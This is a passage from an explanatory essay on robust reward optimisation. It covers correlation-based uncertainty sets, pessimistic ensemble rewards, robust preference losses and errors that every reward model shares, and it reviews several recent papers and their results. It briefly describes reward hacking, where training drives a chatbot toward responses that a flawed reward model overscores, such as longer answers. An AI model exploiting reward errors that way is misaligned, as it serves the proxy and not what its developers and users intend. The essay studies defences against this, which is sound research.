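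The reference policy has a worst case of exactly 0, because every reward in the set averages 0 under it. The trained policies' worst-case results are all negative, so the bound does not certify an improvement in any of the five tasks. The reference policy therefore scores higher than the trained policies on the criterion that the max–min method maximises, which means training must have stopped well short of the solution. The trained policies did improve on the reference policy under the true reward in all five tasks, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

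A smaller set of possible rewards gave more useful guarantees. In Traffic and Pandemic, Liu and colleagues also assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between vehicles. The worst cases over this set were positive, at 0.20 and 0.65. But the guarantee failed, much as the robot's did in the crowded corridor, because the designer had left some of the true reward's features out of the proxy. When Liu and colleagues tested the same policies using the true reward's features, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

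### Choosing the correlation

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r when the true correlation is unknown. They tried a range of values and compared worst-case returns, a comparison that doesn't require the true reward. They settled on values from 0.3 in Traffic to 0.9 in Glucose. These values performed well, but most others did not. They report the true reward for nine values of r in each task except the language task, and only 13 of the 36 resulting policies beat the reference policy. In Traffic, only r = 0.3 and r = 0.4 did.

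The failures at low r are surprising, since a lower r should keep the policy closer to the reference policy and make it safer. They are further evidence that the training did not solve the intended problem.

Choosing a value of r for its results also gives no reason to believe that the true reward is in the set, because that value is not an estimate of the true correlation. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r by obtaining the true reward for a sample of situations. If 100 independent samples had a correlation of 0.5, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval would be 0.34 to 0.63, and a cautious designer could use 0.34.

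This estimate only covers what the reference policy does. In a situation it never visits, the correlation places no limit on the true reward, so the worst case is arbitrarily bad and an ideal solution would avoid such a situation. In practice, training relies on a neural network to recognise these situations. The ORPO policies still entered some of them in Traffic and Tomato, and training the network more thoroughly reduced this. In Pandemic and Glucose the network flagged none, which Liu and colleagues suspect may mean that it missed rare events.

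### Pessimistic scores for language models

The learned reward model for a chatbot can score unusual responses wrongly, and training tends to push the chatbot towards those scored too highly. Developers usually limit this by penalising the chatbot for moving away from an earlier version of itself. Another common defence is to train several reward models and lower the score of any response on which they disagree. To combine the models' scores, developers have used the average, the minimum, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

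Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that these rules are special cases or approximations of one formula. They start with a probability distribution p over the reward of a response. An imagined adversary may replace p with any other distribution Q, but pays β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and p. The lowest total the adversary can achieve is

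pessimistic reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

Here r is the uncertain reward instead of a correlation, and E is the average under p. Suppose two reward models that the developer trusts equally score a response 2 and 0. At β = 1, the adversary raises the probability of the lower score from 50% to 88%. The average reward is then 0.24, and adding the adversary's penalty of 0.33 for changing the probabilities gives 0.57.

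| β | Pessimistic reward | Average minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | −4.00 |

The pessimistic reward approaches the average, 1, as β grows and the minimum, 0, as β shrinks. The variance rule in the last column is exact if the reward has a normal distribution. With two scores and a small β, it gives a reward far below both scores, though no distribution over the two has an average that low. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because a few models give a poor estimate of anything beyond the variance. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

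The same mathematics also gives an optimistic formula, β log E[exp(r/β)], which assigns the response 1.43 instead of the pessimistic formula's 0.57. Hahami and colleagues derive the optimistic version from a Bayesian argument with no adversary, so the caution comes from deciding to guard against the worst case and not from the uncertainty alone.

### What disagreement between reward models can reveal

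Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that the models could give the same response widely different scores. Their method penalises a chatbot more heavily for departing from its original behaviour on responses whose scores are uncertain. For each of seven combinations of three language models and various sources of scores, they fine-tuned 80 policies with the method and 80 without it, then measured how often a policy ended up worse than the original model.

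For GPT-2, a small language model, the method reduced this risk from 29% to 5% without a significant change in the average reward. In the other combinations, the reductions ranged from 5 to 29 percentage points. Banerjee and colleagues call all seven reductions significant, but with 80 policies per method, the three smallest (5 to 7 points) could easily be due to chance. The other four are good evidence that taking disagreement into account makes training more reliable.

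The method assumes that each score equals the true reward plus independent, zero-mean noise. In six of the seven combinations, this was almost true by construction. A large language model gave each response a range of scores, the training reward was a random point in that range, and the "true" reward was its midpoint. Only the GPT-2 experiment used a separate model as the judge, so only it could have exposed a bias common to all the training scores.

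### Training directly on uncertain preferences

Other researchers apply robust optimisation to the human judgements that a chatbot learns from. These judgements may contain mistakes, come from people or prompts unlike those the chatbot will meet, or hide disagreement between raters.

For mistakes, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, consider raters who rank several responses to the same prompt. They allow up to a share ρ of the probability to move from the recorded ranking to other rankings. The robust loss is then exactly

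(1 − ρ) × loss on the recorded ranking + ρ × loss on the worst ranking

The worst ranking is always the reverse of the order that the chatbot currently favours, so a computer can find it by sorting.

With two responses and ρ = 0.1, the loss is smallest when the chatbot's scores imply a 90% chance that the recorded winner is better. Ordinary training would keep pushing that probability towards 100%, even if the rater had made a mistake. Wu and colleagues report that the method largely preserves performance when labels are correct and helps most when errors affect the top of the ranking.

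*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) addresses changes in the population by placing a ball around the distribution of the preference data, using the Wasserstein distance or a divergence. Mandal and co-workers used similar sets in 2025 to protect against shifts in prompts. Sahu and Wells tested their methods on mixtures of preferences not seen in training, and report better results than earlier robust and ordinary methods across several model sizes. They also prove that the squared error in the learned parameters can shrink in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of parameters and n the number of records. Ordinary training has the same rate, so robustness need not slow learning, but the proof assumes linear rewards and data that cover the relevant cases.

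Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, address disagreement between raters by dropping the assumption that one reward can represent everyone's preferences. They work with the probability that a rater prefers one response to another, and look for a policy with a high worst-case win rate against any rival. The uncertainty set contains all preference probabilities within a total divergence ρ of the estimates. Lowering the share of raters who prefer a response from 52% to 49% uses a divergence of 0.002, while lowering it from 90% to 49% uses 0.53, about 300 times as much. The method therefore discounts narrow majorities but largely keeps clear ones.

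Ahmed and colleagues compared their method with a version that treats the estimates as correct. In small artificial games, their method had the better worst-case value on every prompt. On film reviews with several groups of annotators, it did better under most of the altered preferences they tried. Language models judging summaries preferred its output in five of six configurations, and a result at least that good would occur 11% of the time if each were a coin toss. Ahmed and colleagues say that the experiments do not verify the guarantee.

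### Errors that every candidate shares

Disagreement among reward models is useful only where at least one of them is right. If they all give a bad response a score of 2, the pessimistic reward is 2 for every β. This can easily happen because developers usually train the models on the same judgements. If raters tend to prefer longer answers, every model will tend to score longer answers higher. Hahami and colleagues cite a study by Jacob Eisenstein and co-workers, which found that the members of an ensemble can fail in the same way. In Liu and colleagues' language task, an ensemble raised the true reward only from 15.97 to 16.12, while the max–min method reached 16.32 and ORPO reached 16.51.

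Robust training on preferences has the same weakness. In Wu and colleagues' method with two responses, a chatbot trained with ρ below one half still favours the recorded winner, and with a larger ρ it becomes indifferent. It never learns to prefer the other response, so training doesn't correct a mistake that all the raters make. Changing the mixture of raters doesn't help if every group makes the same mistake. A held-out safety test that relies on the same learned scores wouldn't help either.

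The correlation set is better protected, because it includes rewards that no trained model would produce. Its penalty depends on how far a policy moves from the reference policy, whether or not any reward models disagree. But this protection depends on an accurate estimate of r. If the people who supply the "true" rewards for estimating r also prefer long answers, the estimated correlation will be too high and the penalty too small. And if the system's records omit a harm, no function of those records can represent it.

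### Is the trade-off weight still there?

In the worst-case formula, choosing r amounts to choosing a weight on departures from the reference policy:

| Correlation r | Weight √(1 − r²)/r |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 |
| 0.3 | 3.18 |
| 0.1 | 9.95 |

A designer can try to set this weight by measuring a correlation, but choosing λ means deciding how many deliveries a collision is worth, which no data can settle. Similarly, a developer could estimate ρ in Wu and colleagues' method by having experts check a sample of the rankings.

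A particular β is harder to defend. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the penalty on the adversary and the penalty on departing from the earlier chatbot, which removes a separate setting for pessimism. But they say that they do this for simplicity, and that the two could differ by a factor chosen to reflect the desired degree of pessimism, which makes that factor a trade-off weight.

None of these settings determines how much harm is acceptable, because each candidate reward already fixes a trade-off between performance and harm. Suppose the owner of the robot with better tyres is unsure of λ and includes every value from 0.1 to 2 in the uncertainty set. Collisions never increase the reward, so the worst case is always the highest value, λ = 2, and the robust rule chooses Slow. If the range had ended at 0.3, the rule would have chosen Fast, which causes three collisions an hour. The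 result depends only on the upper end of the range, which the owner has to set just as they would have had to set λ.
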